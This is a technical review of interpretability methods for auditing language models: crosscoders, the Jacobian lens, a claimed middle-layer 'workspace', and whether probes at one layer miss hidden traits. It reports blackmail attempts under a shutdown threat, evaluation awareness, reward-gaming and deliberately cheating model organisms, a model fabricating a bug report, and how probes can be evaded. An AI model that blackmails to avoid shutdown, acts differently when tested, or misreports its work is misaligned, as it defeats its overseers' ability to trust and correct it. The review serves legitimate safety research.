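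Despite that gap, the feature may still be the same one at all eight layers. If a concept persists through eight layers, an encoder can detect it at one and ignore the rest. Lindsey and colleagues tested a crosscoder designed to read each feature from a single layer and reconstruct that layer and all later ones. The low input score means only that high decoder norms are not evidence that the encoder detects the feature separately at each of the eight layers.

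The study's other results are more damaging to standard crosscoders. On six text-classification tasks, features from the Pythia-410M crosscoder averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 47.4, compared with 65.0 for separate autoencoders. Demou and colleagues proposed a version that ties each feature's weights together across layers and hides random layers during training. Tying the weights alone raised the F1 score to 74.3 but left the input-based coherence at about 2. Hiding layers as well doubled the coherence but lowered the F1 score to 68.1, so the better classification did not come from spreading features over more layers. Hiding layers also rewards features that depend on several layers, so the greater spread is partly a product of the training method.

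When a crosscoder treats directions at different layers as one feature, an auditor can test this by fitting a separate detector at each layer and checking whether the detectors respond to the same tokens, especially tokens where the proposed feature might actually be two. The auditor can then delete the feature's direction at one layer at a time and check whether the effects are similar.

### What a safety report can say about a feature

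*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network might not use a feature even if a label such as "deception" describes it well. It also cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation.

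A feature's label alone is enough to report that a feature in a specific layer 20 dictionary was active on certain deceptive responses, and how often it was active on honest ones, but any stronger claim needs more evidence.

| Statement | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The same information is readable at layer 12 | A detector fitted at layer 12 that works on the same new examples |
| The features at layers 12 and 20 are the same | Closely matching inputs, including unusual cases, and similar effects when changed |
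| The layer-20 feature depends on the layer-12 feature | Deleting the earlier one weakens the later one |
| The model uses the feature to deceive | Changing the feature changes deceptive behaviour and little else |

For the last statement, Barez and colleagues recommend checking necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Deleting the feature should remove the behaviour, activating it alone should produce the behaviour, and the feature should affect only the concept in its label.

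A report should not treat an inactive deception feature as evidence that the model is honest. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. A general deception feature could likewise stay inactive on one kind of lie, even at the layer where the auditor found it.

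## The claim that reportable thoughts sit in the middle layers

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic proposed a general reason to inspect one part of a network rather than another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) argues that a language model holds a small set of concepts in a form it can put into words and reason with. The team found these concepts only in a band of layers between the early processing of the input and the final choice of the next word. They call the band a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious by entering a store shared by many brain systems. If the band exists, an auditor looking for an unspoken plan should look there, whether or not models are conscious.

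Most of the evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team repeated key results on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and Opus 4.5, a larger one.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the model's output step directly to *h*(*l*), the vector at layer *l*:

*p* = softmax(*W* norm(*h*(*l*)))

Here norm rescales the vector, and *W* is the output vocabulary matrix, which has one row of weights per token and gives each a score. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that all layers share coordinates, so that a direction representing "red" at the end of the network also represents it at layer *l*.

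The logit lens's assumption is reasonable near the final layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream and few additions remain, but it fails in earlier layers. On a prompt that required Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" and then "red", the logit lens listed both words in the later layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" at relative depths below 0.58.

The Jacobian lens replaces the assumption with a measurement. A small change to the vector at layer *l* and position *t* affects the final vector at that position and at every later position *t*′. For small enough changes the effect is linear:

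change in *h*(last, *t*′) ≈ [∂*h*(last, *t*′)/∂*h*(*l*, *t*)] × change in *h*(*l*, *t*)

The term in brackets is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes. When *t*′ equals *t*, the Jacobian is the sum of the identity matrix, which passes the change on unaltered, and a second matrix, which gives the change's effect on what the later layers add. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix.

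A Jacobian from one prompt depends on what the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged over prompts and positions:

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(last, *t*′)/∂*h*(*l*, *t*) over all prompts and all pairs with *t*′ ≥ *t*

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and each sequence contains 128 × 129/2 = 8,256 such pairs. For Sonnet 4.5 they took the second-to-last layer as the endpoint, because including the last one sometimes made the word lists noisier. The lens then applies the model's usual output step:

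lens(*h*(*l*)) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*(*l*) *h*(*l*)))

A made-up example with a stream of two numbers and no rescaling shows how the lenses differ. The output step scores the word "test" by the second number. At layer 5 the model stores the concept in the first number, so the activation is (1, 0). Layer 8 then adds 0.8 times the first number to the second. At layer 5 the logit lens gives "test" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens includes layer 8's effect and gives 0.8. If layer 8 does this in only half of all contexts, the Jacobian lens gives the average, 0.4, even in a context where the model will not say the word. This is intended, because the lens is meant to detect concepts that the model could express. But if layer 8 adds the amount in half of all contexts and subtracts it in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens misses a concept that affects the output in every context.

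To compare the lenses, the team wrote six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though on two it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens. The tuned lens did worst. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tended to list the eventual answer from the early layers onward. The order reversed when the lenses were used to predict the next token. The tuned lens did best, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network.

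The team also tested whether the model uses the concepts that the lens lists. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens lists "spider" at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component, the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. A word on the list is therefore better evidence that the model uses a concept than a probe's accuracy is, at least for factual reasoning of this kind.

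### Evidence for three bands

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about layer 38 and layer 92, but these numbers are percentages of depth. The team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100. An invited review by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the original numbering. For one experiment, it gives layers 9 to 13 and 18 to 22 where the published paper has 38 to 54 and 75 to 92. Dividing the reviewers' numbers by 24 and rounding gives the published percentages.

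The workspace runs from a relative depth of 0.38 to 0.92, with layers sampled about 0.04 apart. In an 80-layer model, the same proportions would give layers 30 to 73. This range covers more than half the network, so "middle layers" is a loose description and does not identify a single layer to read.

Four measurements based on the lens divide the network at about the same places.

| Measurement | Early layers | Workspace | Last few layers |
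|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | Similar to each other | Similar to each other | Similar to each other |
| Next-word accuracy of the lens | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of word scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence across tokens | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |

For the similarity measurement, the team compared how each layer arranges the lens's word directions. At every layer, each word has a direction, and *K*(*l*) is the table of similarities between all pairs of these directions, adjusted so that its rows and columns average zero. The similarity of layers *l* and *m* is

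CKA(*l*, *m*) = (*K*(*l*) · *K*(*m*)) / (|*K*(*l*)| |*K*(*m*)|)

where CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. If all the directions rotate together between two layers, the tables stay the same and the CKA is 1, so the measure ignores the kind of drift that breaks a transferred probe. The results formed three blocks. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only some of the layers makes the edges look sharper than they are, and that in some models the change is more gradual or the blocks have smaller blocks inside them.

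Next-word accuracy is the share of positions where the lens's top words include the token the model predicts. A steep rise in the last layers suggests that they mainly prepare the output.

Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the standardized scores, minus 3 so that normally distributed noise gives zero. It is near zero in the first third of the network, where the lens's word scores look like noise, and high later on, where a few words clearly stand out.

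The team measured persistence by checking how often the lens's top word at one token is still its top word a few tokens later, compared with shuffled positions. A topic or plan should last for several tokens, whereas a reading tied to the current or next word should change at every step. Persistence was highest in the middle of the network.

These measurements all use the same averaged matrix, so they are not independent. In the early layers, the lens's word directions lie in a small subspace, so the lens cannot tell many words apart, whatever the activations contain. That alone could make the scores look like noise and keep accuracy and persistence low. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the early layers might hold content that the lens can't read.

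### The ambiguous-input experiment

The best evidence that the finding is not purely an artefact comes from an experiment whose main measurement does not use the lens. The experiment tests the neuroscientific theory's prediction that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. When Dehaene and colleagues first reviewed the work, they objected that the team had not shown this, and proposed giving the model inputs of graded strength. The ambiguous-input results appeared in a later draft.

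The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed them with a token whose embedding was a mixture of two countries, A and B:

*e* = (1 − *α*) *e*<sub>B</sub> + *α* *e*<sub>A</sub>

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised *α* in steps from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

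share(*α*) = (*h*(*α*) − *h*(0)) · (*h*(1) − *h*(0)) / |*h*(1) − *h*(0)|²

If a layer passes the mixture on unchanged, a 30% share of A in the input gives a share of about 0.3. The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about layer 38, the model represented one country instead of a mixture, with the share staying close to 0 or 1 and switching abruptly between them at some value of *α*.

Something changes about a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5, and the lens did not create that change. But layer 38 is not a sharp boundary. In a follow-up analysis, the range of *α* over which the switch happened narrowed most steeply between layers 21 and 42. After the team removed the activations' lens components, many activations from the most ambiguous mixtures were still unresolved around halfway through the network. The experiment also doesn't support the claim that the workspace ends at layer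 92, because the switch stays sharp from layer 38 onwards.

The results also have a simpler explanation. Even without a workspace, a network that identifies its input words in a series of nonlinear steps would turn a mixed embedding into one country or the other. The model probably has to identify which country a token names before it can reason about that country, but identifying the country isn't the same as having the concept available for reasoning and report.

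Earlier results give another reason not to dismiss the layers before the band. Apollo Research's deception probe and the original evaluation-awareness probe both worked well in Llama 3.3 70B at relative depths just under 0.3. Those probes may have relied partly on wording, and the workspace may start earlier in Llama than in Claude. Still, the results show that a linear probe can read safety-relevant distinctions at depths where the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in Claude.

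### Removing test awareness from the workspace

The safety case rests mainly on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model was still reading them, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail" (as the fragment "black"), then "threat" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognized the situation as staged.

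Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They picked 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", from those that ranked in the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt. They removed these tokens' directions from the activations throughout the workspace, at every token position, and ran each version 30 times with and without the removal.

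| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If removing the directions had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the half of the runs with the directions removed only about once in 10,000 times. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the result as a sign that the model's original good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing it was being evaluated. Any such dependence was limited, since the model still declined in 93% of those runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

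Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in his review for the same collection that the experiment is confounded. Removing the direction for "test" may only stop the model from writing the word. The model reads its own written reasoning, so never writing "this is a test" could change what it does next, even if it still recognized the test internally.

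Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. If the 7% rate seen after the removal had applied to those runs, about four would have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. The comparison is imperfect, because runs in which the model did not mention a test may differ in other ways.

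Another of the team's experiments suggests how to separate the two explanations. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it. One described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model was asked to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. If removing the test-related directions only at layers 38 to 54 also increased blackmail, while leaving the model able to write about tests, a ban on certain words would no longer be a good explanation.

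That version would also give more information about layers. Removing the directions from the whole band at once can't show which part of the band matters, or whether removing them before the band would have had the same effect.

The lens can also be used to detect evaluation awareness. For Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, and averaged the result over the workspace. This score separated positions that another interpretability method had labelled as test-aware from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.853. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the score on all eleven sets tried. But the labels may be wrong, and only 10 of 16 sets of evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. In two model organisms, the lens also listed words such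 as "secretly" and "reward" that matched their hidden traits.

### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that reading the workspace is enough to monitor a model, partly because a model can use information that does not appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The lens listed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping every lens direction for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

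Line-breaking is a well-practised skill, and the team warns that a harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforces it enough. Deception might therefore show up in the workspace when a model has to work out how to deceive someone, but not after it has deceived in the same way thousands of times. The team has no method for predicting which tasks will use the workspace.

The lens's word directions also capture little of the activations, since the best combination of a few dozen explains at most 10% of the variance at any position. They can still affect the answer more than the rest does. In a variant of the spider experiment, the team represented each unspoken concept by a difference of averages, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of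 trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions at later layers, its success rate fell to 6%. This is strong evidence that the lens directions matter most for two-step factual questions, but it doesn't show that the other 90% of the variance is irrelevant to deception.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. An extended version, with directions for about 12,700 common words, listed "blackmail" in full where the original gave "black". The extended version needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and it has some of the tuned lens's tendency to list the answer too early.

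Even a correct word can mislead, because the lens does not show how concepts relate. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail test, apparently because the model thought the scenario was staged. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug and report it as real. An auditor who saw only the word could not tell whether the model had noticed a deception or was planning one.

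### Outside reviews and replications

The reviewers disagree about the comparison with the brain more than about the experiments. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, call the work a landmark but want more tests of whether the workspace's limits resemble those of the human one. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness doubt that "broadcast" means the same thing in a network without clearly separate modules as it does in the brain. These questions matter little to an auditor, who needs to know whether models store intermediate results in a readable form and at which layers.

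Nanda is persuaded that the middle layers store such results and that the Jacobian lens is useful for finding them, but is less sure that the detailed structure carries over to other models. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, using 25 text sequences instead of 1,000. When they compared the layers' word directions, they again found blocks, but less clean ones. The workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five across the network.

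The other results on Qwen were mixed. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in translation prompts and in prompts with spelling mistakes. The experiments on planned rhymes and mental arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to either a mistake in the replication or the weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the direction for the final answer always worked better than swapping the one for the intermediate concept. The team had expected the intermediate concept to matter more in the earlier layers, and suspects that the questions were too easy. So far, work outside Anthropic supports the general idea that intermediate results are readable, but not the boundaries at 0.38 and 0.92.

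Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. For example, an auditor who hadn't thought of a prompt injection might see "injection" in the lens's output and then look for other evidence.

The Jacobian lens did worse in an independent test on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test compared it with the logit lens by measuring how highly each ranked the token that the model would predict next. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text did not help.

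This result is weak evidence about the three bands. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the GPT-2 test did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse at predicting tokens one to five places further ahead too, which is a bigger problem because Nanda credits most of its measured advantage to including later tokens. The results also depended heavily on how the lens was fitted. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the typical rank in the early layers about twentyfold, though the logit lens still did much better.

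The GPT-2 results are a good reason to check the lens on each new model before relying on it. They can't settle whether large models have a workspace, because a model that rarely reasons in several unspoken steps may have few intermediate results to store. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a weaker workspace or none. A fairer test would use questions that a small model can answer only by working out an unstated concept, then check whether that concept appears in a distinct band of layers and whether replacing it there with another concept changes the answer.

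## Whether reading one layer can miss relevant cognition

Even if a model's unspoken reasoning does take place in a middle band of layers, the band may cover half the network, and most inspections read a single layer. An auditor who reads layer 40 of an 80-layer model and finds no sign of deception might conclude that there was none. The argument against drawing that conclusion has four steps:

1. The auditor reads one layer, usually at a few token positions and with a method that detects only some kinds of pattern, such as a linear probe.
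2. Relevant content can be missing from that reading. The model may not have computed it yet, may already have turned it into something else, or may hold it in a form that the method can't detect.
3. Content that is missing from the reading can still affect what the model does.
4. A clean reading therefore does not show that the content is absent from the model.

Reading one layer can miss relevant cognition, but a reading that finds nothing concerning can still be useful evidence. Its strength depends on how often the method misses content that is there.

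### How content can be missing from a reading

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that reading one layer can be enough, at least for quirks that leave strong traces. Its method compares a model's activations before and after extra training. As is typical, it uses only a small part of them, the middle layer and the first five tokens of each text. The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected the richest representations there. They tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. An AI agent given the results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

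A model that works in several steps has different results at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered as 49. The model has to work out 21 and then 42 to reach that answer. At the last token of the prompt, 21 was the first of the three numbers to top the Jacobian lens's list, at a relative depth of about 0.71. The number 42 followed about 0.08 later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that the model used the numbers at those depths. An auditor who looked only at the top word at one layer would see a single step of the calculation. A longer list might show more, because all three numbers began rising in the rankings together near the start of the band.

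Two methods applied to the same layers can also disagree. When Sonnet 4.5 read a past-tense sentence, the output of a linear probe for tense shifted by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed low on the lens's list. In a model organism trained to please the systems that grade AI responses, the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of responses, but the logit lens listed neither.

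Content that the lens cannot read can still guide behaviour. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The continuation must have relied on information about the language that the swap did not change.

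These examples concern harmless tasks. An automated audit by the same team is closer to the situation in the argument. An AI investigator had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. It could request the lens's top 25 words at any token position, but only from one layer, at a relative depth of 0.71. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The investigator found no Russian-related words at the earlier positions and concluded that the model had not represented the user as Russian there.

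According to the test's answer key, that conclusion was wrong. The key came from a natural language autoencoder, a different method that is trained to describe activations in sentences. The autoencoder had read the same layer as the lens. If the key is right, the information was at that layer and the lens failed to show it, so the choice of layer did not cause the error. The key could also be wrong, because these autoencoders sometimes invent details.

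### How much of a word list one layer shows

If different content is readable at different layers, reading more layers should reveal more of it. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by giving the model lists of 80 comma-separated words. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top 25.

With unrelated words, only one or two were visible at a single layer (relative depth 0.79). Counting every word that reached the top 25 at any sampled layer in the band raised the number to about six. The count stayed flat as the list went on because older words dropped out. The team concludes that the model can store different concepts in different layers.

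A simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well. The band contains 14 of the 25 layers that the team sampled. Suppose the model holds the same six words at all 14, but each word's rank fluctuates, giving it a 25% chance of reaching the top 25 at any one layer. On average, 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 words would be visible at a single layer. If the fluctuations were independent, an average of 6 × (1 − 0.75¹⁴) ≈ 5.9 would be visible at one or more of the 14 layers. Ranks at neighbouring layers are probably not independent, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that the counts alone are not enough to establish a division of labour between layers.

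Under either explanation, if the word that matters is one of six unrelated words, an auditor reading one layer would see it only about a sixth to a third of the time.

A hidden aim may be easier to spot than an arbitrary word because it can make several related words appear. When the 80 words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were visible after the first few, including words the model had not read yet. Similarly, when a model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks received an ordinary request for code, "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick" and "hidden" appeared together between depths of 0.62 and 0.75. An auditor is much less likely to miss all five of these words than to miss a single one.

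Token position also matters. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour. An auditor who reads the right layer a few tokens too late may therefore miss the relevant words.

### Whether anything can bypass a layer

The best objection to the argument is that nothing in a standard transformer can bypass a layer. Let *H*(*l*) be the activations at layer *l* at every token position. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's activations and fixed weights, so

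next-token probabilities = *G*(*H*(40))

where *G* stands for everything that layers 41 to 80 do. Two runs with the same *H*(40) would have the same activations at every later layer. If the model works out a deceptive plan at layer 60 and the plan affects its answer, *H*(40) already determined that plan. An auditor with the whole of *H*(40) therefore has all the information the later layers will use.

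The objection holds only if the auditor has the activations at all positions. Attention at layer 41 can take information from layer 40 at any earlier token, so a plan can reach the answer through vectors the auditor never collected. The auditor also has to keep collecting as the model writes, because each new token has its own layer-40 vector, which can depend on layers below 40 at earlier positions.

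The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues seems to remove even this requirement. If the final vector at the last token almost surely determines the prompt, it also determines everything the model computes from that prompt. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but models store them with limited precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. The limited precision seems to matter little in practice, because the last-token vectors of different prompts stayed well apart in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked layer by layer.

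The reply to the objection is that determining something is different from displaying it. The number 10,403 determines its prime factors, 101 and 103, but they aren't visible in its digits. Trial division finds them quickly. It would take impractically long for the product of two 300-digit primes, even though that product also fully determines its factors.

Activations can likewise determine a prompt without making it easy to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm works through the text one position at a time, trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the vector observed there. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method for it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats it as settled that a single correct answer exists, and computing it efficiently as the difficult part. Recovering the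 prompt wouldn't help an auditor anyway, since the auditor already has it and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

The only sure way to get the layer-60 plan from *H*(40) is to run layers 41 to 60 of the model, and the auditor would then have to read layer 60. A more powerful probe at layer 40 could do some of those layers' computation itself, but it might also detect things the model never computes.

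The objection still limits the argument. It rules out a hidden channel around the layer, and it means that when an inspection of a complete layer misses something the model goes on to compute, a better method at the same layer could in principle have found it. Probes sometimes predict later behaviour from an intermediate layer, as Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe did. So "layer 40 misses the plan" means that a particular method, applied to particular activations, misses the plan.

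### When only the consequence of a thought survives

An auditor can also read a layer that is too late. Suppose a model recognizes at layer 10 that a prompt is a test and uses this at layer 20 to set its level of caution, but the recognition is overwritten by layer 40. A second model sets its caution according to whether the request is harmful. If the auditor reads only the level of caution at layer 40, the two models can look the same.

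| Situation | Model that responds to tests | Model that responds to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a test | Cautious | Cautious |
| Harmful request in real use | Not cautious | Cautious |

The auditor sees only the first row, where the two models look the same. The reading shows caution, which an auditor would probably take as a good sign, although the first model will comply with harmful requests once it no longer classifies its input as a test. A reading at layer 10 would reveal the difference, and so would a harmful request that looks like real use.

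The objection about determination is weaker here, because *H*(40) determines only what later layers compute. Two different sets of activations at layer 10 could in principle lead to the same activations at layer 40. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that an exact match is very unlikely, so some trace of the recognition would almost certainly remain at layer 40, but practical probes might be unable to use it.

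The example is hypothetical, and real layers may not completely cancel an earlier contribution. The blackmail experiment supports part of the example, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when the researchers removed its test-related directions. But they removed those directions throughout the band, so the result can't show that the recognition fades by a certain layer while its effect on caution remains.

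### Planted quirks that show at some layers and not others

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the choice of layer can determine whether an inspection succeeds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they trained 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

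The team mainly wanted to know whether the way a quirk is trained affects how easily inspection methods find it. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The OLMo models showed the cake quirk in about 30% of relevant responses, the Italian food quirk in 12% and the submarine quirk in 80%.

They then applied four inspection methods, mostly to the difference between a model's activations and those of the same model before the quirk was added:

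- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens turned the difference into lists of words. A language model that knew the quirk marked the relevant ones.
- For steering, the team added the difference to the activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. An AI investigator that did not know the quirk compared the answers with unsteered ones and guessed what it was.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. An investigator that did not know the quirk read their descriptions and made a guess.

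An appendix compares layers in OLMo, which has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The team used the middle layer (7) and the last two (14 and 15), but the oracles read only layers 7 and 14.

The logit lens score is the total probability of the quirk-related words among the top 100, averaged over token positions. The team scored each model for quirks it did not have to estimate the noise floor. At layer 7, only the submarine models scored above that floor. Their scores follow, except for the models trained on synthetic documents, which the team excluded because the quirk was too easy to guess from those models' ordinary answers.

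| Training data | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data within the original training | 0.005% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Preference data added afterwards, mixed with other data | 0.024% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Preference data added afterwards, alone | 0.029% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Example responses, mixed with other data | 0.048% | 0.75% | 16.2% |
| Example responses, alone | 0.043% | 0.33% | 68.7% |

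Szablewski and colleagues describe the later layers as roughly ten times stronger, but the individual scores vary much more than that. The increase ranges from about 8-fold to about 340-fold from layer 7 to layer 14, and from about 340-fold to 1,600-fold from layer 7 to layer 15.

Later layers did not always score higher, even with the logit lens. In six of the seven Italian-food models, the score was higher at layer 7 than at layer 14, though the team counts all the layer-7 scores for this quirk as noise. The best layer for steering clearly depended on the quirk. The middle layer worked considerably better for Italian food, and the late layers worked better for submarines. Activation oracles performed well overall at both of their layers, but for a given model they often did much better at one than the other, with no consistent pattern.

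These results support the second step of the argument. The models' answers showed that they had the quirks, yet a standard method could find a quirk at one layer and miss it at another. The cause is less clear. The logit lens usually works poorly on earlier layers, which may be the only reason for the weak results at layer 7, and the quirk may have been present there in another form.

### What an auditor who does not know the answer would see

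The paper's headline scores use the best layer for each model, chosen from two layers for the oracles and three for the other methods. A layer counts as best if its output matches the right answer, so an auditor who doesn't already know the model's quirk can't choose the layer this way.

In an invented example, an auditor using steering identifies the Italian-food quirk 80% of the time at layer 7 and 20% at layer 14, and the submarine quirk 20% of the time at layer 7 and 80% at layer 14. Using the best layer for each quirk gives a score of 80% on both. An auditor who always uses the same layer averages 50% across the two, and one who settled on layer 14 after some success with submarines would miss the food preference four times out of five.

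The failure would not be obvious to the auditor, because the investigator has to propose a quirk whatever it is shown. The auditor might get "favours Italian food" from layer 7 and an unrelated guess from layer 14, without knowing which is right. For a quirk like this one, the auditor could find out by asking the model for dinner suggestions. Testing every guess from every layer this way could bring the auditor close to the best-layer score. Testing would be much harder for a behaviour that appears only in rare situations or that the model conceals during tests.

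Picking the best layer also inflates the scores slightly, and the published confidence intervals for the oracles do not correct for this.

Choosing the right layer would often not have been enough to detect the quirk. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens without subtracting the original model's activations, the total probability of quirk-related words never exceeded 0.1% at any of the three layers. The submarine model scored 68.7% at layer 15 with the subtraction and about 0.001% without it. An auditor using the logit lens without access to the original model would have seen almost no sign of the quirk at any of these layers.

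The training method also made a large difference. Even at the best layer, the oracles averaged 41% accuracy on the directly trained organisms and 11% on those whose quirk data had been part of the original preference training, which is the more realistic method. The team also tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma, where only one of the 12 models scored above the noise floor. That test used a single dictionary at layer 22 of 26, so its near-null result can't be extended to other layers.

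How reassuring a clean reading should be depends on the method's detection rate. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the hidden trait before the inspection, *d* the chance that the method detects it if it is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm. After a clean reading, the probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose *p* is 10% and *f* is 1%. If the method detects the trait 90% of the time at the chosen layer (*d* = 90%), a clean reading lowers the probability of the trait to about 1%. If *d* is 20%, the probability falls only to about 8%. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that *d* can vary greatly between layers, and that an auditor who has not tested the method on similar traits will not know its value.

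### The gap between planted quirks and real scheming

None of this evidence shows that a deployed monitor has missed real scheming because it read the wrong layer. *The Model Organism Lottery* studies harmless quirks that researchers planted in models with about a billion parameters. A plan that a large model develops on its own might leave a stronger or weaker trace across many layers.

A real layer-related failure would be hard to document. Most monitors in use today read text, so there have been few chances for one to occur. Researchers also have few test cases. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of probes for secret cooperation between AI agents, cites earlier work on the scarcity of labelled cases in which a model deceives without being told to. In the cases researchers do use, the deception is often easy to see. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*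 (2026) points out that in Apollo Research's test data, it was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. Such data can't show how often a probe catches deception that a reader of the text would miss.

When an inspection fails, the layer is only one possible cause. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours. Some tools that worked on these models in isolation failed when an AI investigator had to use them in an audit. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* notes that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes that catch other models with hidden goals. If such a model has no sense that it is being deceptive, a deception probe may detect nothing at any layer.

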